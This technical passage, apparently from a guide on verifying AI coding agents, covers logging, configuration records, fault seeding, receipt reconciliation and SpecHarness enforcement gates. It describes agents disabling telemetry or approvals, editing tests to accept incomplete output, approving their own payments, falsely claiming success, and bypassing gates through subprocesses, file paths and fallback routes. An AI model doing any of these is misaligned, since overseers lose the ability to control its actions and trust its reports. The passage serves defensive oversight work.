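A log is also unreliable if somebody can quietly switch it off. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own files, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, so an agent can't redirect the log by editing the project it is working on. Claude Code exports no telemetry to the customer until somebody enables it, and recording commands and tool arguments requires a second setting. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, administrators can lock the data's destination, but a developer can still disable part of the telemetry unless administrators also lock the setting that controls it.

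### Recording the configuration of each run

To interpret a log, a reader also has to know how the runtime was set up at the time. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a standard description for this purpose. It divides the runtime into eight components, among them the tools, the sandbox, the permission rules and the handling of retries and timeouts. It consists of five records:

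- what the vendor ships in a release
- which parts may change afterwards
- the configuration in force when a run begins
- every material change during the run, with the old and new values, who asked for it and who authorised it
- the configuration and the outcome at the end

Gertler and colleagues use Claude Code as an example and conclude that it produces none of the last three records automatically, although people can partly reconstruct the changes from its logs. They recommend generating the description from the actual configuration where possible, because a separately maintained document soon goes out of date.

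But if the runtime generates the description, the description is only as trustworthy as the runtime. An agent that can disable an approval might also leave the change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues would therefore store the records where the agent can't write. Storing them there still doesn't show that the runtime recorded every event or that the recorded command is the one that ran, so they also want people to compare the records with independent observations. They cite an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which about 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed entries, all small in scale.

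### Five checks and their costs

No single check finds every form of the retry fault, so the following scheme combines five. The times given are rough guesses for a specification as small as the one for approvals. A specification as large as CCF's takes longer.

| Check | When | Cost | What it misses | Who acts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare tools and permissions with the specification's constants | Every change to code or settings | Seconds | New behaviour under old settings | Whoever made the change |
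| Validate traces from tests | Every merge | A few weeks to set up, then minutes | Untested paths and unlogged steps | The developer and the specification's owner |
| Seed faults in the code and the logs | Every release | A day or two | Kinds of fault that nobody thought of | The specification's owner |
| Check a sample of production logs | All the time | Storage, and access to sensitive data | Rare faults and unlogged steps | The engineer on call |
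| Reconcile the logs with receipts | Every day | One integration per provider | Tools that issue no receipts | Somebody who can stop payments |

The team can compare the specification's constants with the runtime's settings, but the approval specification has only one constant, `Calls`. They would have to add others, such as the tools that need approval, the people who may approve, and the number of automatic retries, which here is 0. If the new retry feature has a setting for that number, the comparison shows that it is 2 instead of 0 before any customer pays twice. The comparison misses the change if the developer hard-coded the number.

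The check should compare the runtime with the specification, not with last week's settings. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, an agent first edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval for that tool. Each change may look minor compared with the one before. The check should also block any change that creates a mismatch, which OpenClaw's check did not do because it was only informational.

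**Validating test traces.** A simulated payment provider that always answers immediately never triggers a retry, so every trace passes. The tests need a provider that makes the payment but replies after the time limit. They also need crashes, repeated messages and simultaneous calls.

After each set of tests, the checking tool should print two lists. The first contains the specification's actions that no event matched. If the team has added `Reject(c)` and it is on this list, either no test rejects a call or the code for rejections logs nothing. The second contains logged events that match no action. Suppose the developer did log the retry, but as a new event type, `tool_retry`. A parser that skips unknown events would discard the only evidence of the retry, and the trace would pass. Unknown events should therefore fail the check until somebody decides what they mean. Codex's new label for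 automated reviewers would also appear on the second list.

**Sampling production logs.** The sample should consist of whole sessions, because a run looks like a violation if its approval is left out of the sample. If 100 duplicate payments a day occur in different sessions, checking 1% of sessions has about a 63% chance of catching at least one on the first day. The simple monitor that counts approvals and runs takes little enough compute to check every session, so only full trace validation needs the sample.

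### Seeding faults

The team can add faults on purpose to see which ones its checks catch. The table shows the result each method should produce for five such faults. These results apply when another approved payment is waiting and approvals and receipts both include the amount.

| Seeded fault | Log with call names | Log without call names | Receipts compared with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on a spent approval | Caught | Missed | Caught |
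| The same retry, unlogged | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A payment that nobody approved | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| A different amount from the approved one | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An agent that approves its own request | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The log with names and the receipts together catch four of the five faults. They miss the agent that approves its own payments, which may matter more than the other four faults together, so the team should report the missed fault along with the 80% detection rate. Catching it requires logging who approved each call and adding the approver to the specification.

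A developer can test the checking tool itself by taking a good log and deleting an approval, duplicating a run or swapping two entries. The tool should reject each altered log. It will usually miss a deleted run, for the same reason it misses the unlogged retry.

The share of seeded faults that a check misses also gives a rough first estimate of the miss rate m in the safety case's calculation. It is rough because people choose faults they can imagine, and real ones may be harder to catch.

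### Comparing logs with receipts

An independent record is one that neither the agent nor the faulty code can change. For payments, the provider's receipts usually qualify. The runtime should send the call's identifier with each payment so that the receipt includes it. Otherwise two legitimate payments of the same amount would look like one payment made twice.

For each call, the number of receipts should equal the number of logged runs and never exceed the number of approvals. Different mismatches suggest different causes:

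| Receipts | Logged runs | Approvals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | The runtime made two payments on one approval |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | The same, but it logged only one |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | The runtime broke the rule, but one attempt had no effect |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Somebody paid without going through the runtime |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The payment failed, or its receipt is late |

A receipt with no logged run is especially useful to look for, because no other check can find it. An agent with shell access and the provider's password could cause this mismatch.

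Reconciliation is slow, since receipts may arrive hours after a payment, and many tools don't issue receipts at all. If an agent deletes a file on the machine it runs on, the closest equivalent to a receipt is an operating system log, which an agent with enough privileges might be able to alter.

### After an alarm

If the alarm comes from production, the engineer on call should first switch off retries or payments, then use the receipts to find out who paid twice. The developer and the specification's owner don't need to decide what to change until that is done. The developer shouldn't decide alone, because loosening `Run(c)` is the easiest way to make the alarm stop.

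The plainest repair is to require a new approval for every retry. That would annoy users when the provider never received the first attempt. A better one is to ask the provider what happened and give the approval back only if no payment took place. The specification then needs another action:

```
Fail(c) == /\ runs[c] > 0
           /\ approved' = approved \cup {c}
           /\ runs' = [runs EXCEPT ![c] = @ - 1]
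           /\ UNCHANGED <<pending, grants>>
```

The proof still works because `Fail(c)` lowers `runs[c]` by one and raises `u(c)` by at most one, so `runs[c] + u(c)` doesn't grow and stays within `grants[c]`. The log `Request(a)`, `Approve(a)`, `Run(a)`, `Fail(a)`, `Run(a)` now passes, and the original faulty log still fails at its fourth event.

`runs[c]` now counts only the runs that may have had an effect. The specification can't be used to check whether the provider confirmed a failure, so the logging code must record `Fail(c)` only when the provider did. If a developer makes the code record it after every timeout, the duplicate payments pass the check again and show up only in the receipts.

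### Letting the specification decide

Apart from the checks before release, all of these methods detect a duplicate payment only after it has happened. Enforcement can prevent it. The team could put a gate in front of the payment tool that requires every call to use up an approval before the tool starts. The gate would stop the retry because no approval would be left.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, extend enforcement from single actions to the agent's claim that it has finished. Their system, SpecHarness, dates from September 2026. Its specifications are task instructions, guidelines and descriptions of skills in ordinary language, and it works as follows:

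1. A language model splits the instructions into separate requirements and links each to its source. A requirement becomes binding only if a program can check it reliably. The others remain advice.
2. The agent proposes an action. SpecHarness compares it with the binding requirements and allows it, blocks it or treats it as unclear.
3. After the action, a trusted program examines the result and ignores the agent's own account of it. A validator decides whether the requirement is met, and SpecHarness stores the verdict with the versions of everything it depends on.
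4. If one of those things changes, the verdict becomes stale, and the validator has to run again.
5. The agent can finish only when every binding requirement has a current passing verdict.

In the fourth step, evidence should expire. Li and colleagues tested this idea with 248 deliberate changes to files, settings, validators and other dependencies. SpecHarness marked all 595 affected verdicts as stale. When they switched off this marking, outdated evidence still counted after all 248 changes.

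They also tested validators on deliberate violations before relying on them. For one benchmark, SkillsBench, they tried 278 candidate validators on 1,946 cases, including 834 deliberate violations, and let only 250 of the validators block an agent.

SkillsBench has 87 tasks that require agents to use tools and produce files. Across seven models, SpecHarness raised the average pass rate from 61.1% to 73.1%. The share of runs that ended in an accepted claim of success but failed the official tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. With SpecHarness, agents used 1.53 times as many tokens and took 1.24 times as long, not counting preparing each task's requirements.

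These gains don't come from enforcement alone, because SpecHarness also gave agents feedback and chances to repair their work. In a partial test with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the stored verdicts lowered the pass rate only from 85.1% to 81.6%, but raised false claims of success from 6.9% to 25.3%. This suggests that the verdicts helped mainly by keeping bad work from being accepted.

### Why enforcement is not enough

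In the remaining 12.8% of runs, about 78 of 609, every binding requirement had a passing verdict but the task still failed the official tests. Either the requirements were incomplete, a validator was too weak, or the tests covered something SpecHarness could not enforce.

An enforced approval rule can be wrong in the same way. If somebody had added an exception for retries to `Run(c)`, the gate would apply it and let every duplicate payment through, and the logs would still match the specification.

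When an enforced specification is too strict for a new feature, the feature stops working and people complain. Nobody complains when the specification is too permissive, so a team that responds only to complaints will gradually loosen its rules.

A stricter gate can also stop an agent from completing tasks it would otherwise complete. When Li and colleagues let unqualified validators block agents, false claims of success fell from 6.9% to 5.7%, but SpecHarness preserved only 90.3% of the successes that the agent had achieved without it, down from 96.8%.

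Finally, a call may go around the gate. Li and colleagues ran 1,628 tests of the routes by which an agent might act and found 11 ways past the controls. Four used subprocesses (programs started by another program), three exploited the handling of file paths, two used an alternative route, and two used a fallback route. They excluded the affected routes from their claim that nothing can bypass SpecHarness. They could control every route to the relevant action for only 44% of the binding requirements for SkillsBench. For the other 56%, SpecHarness checks the result afterwards, which would be too late for a payment.

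The retry feature could easily be a fallback route of this kind. If its code calls the provider directly, the gate never receives the second call, and the gate's log shows one approval and one payment. The team would still need the receipts to notice the other payment. They could prevent it by giving the provider's password only to the gate, so that the retry code can't pay without going through the gate.
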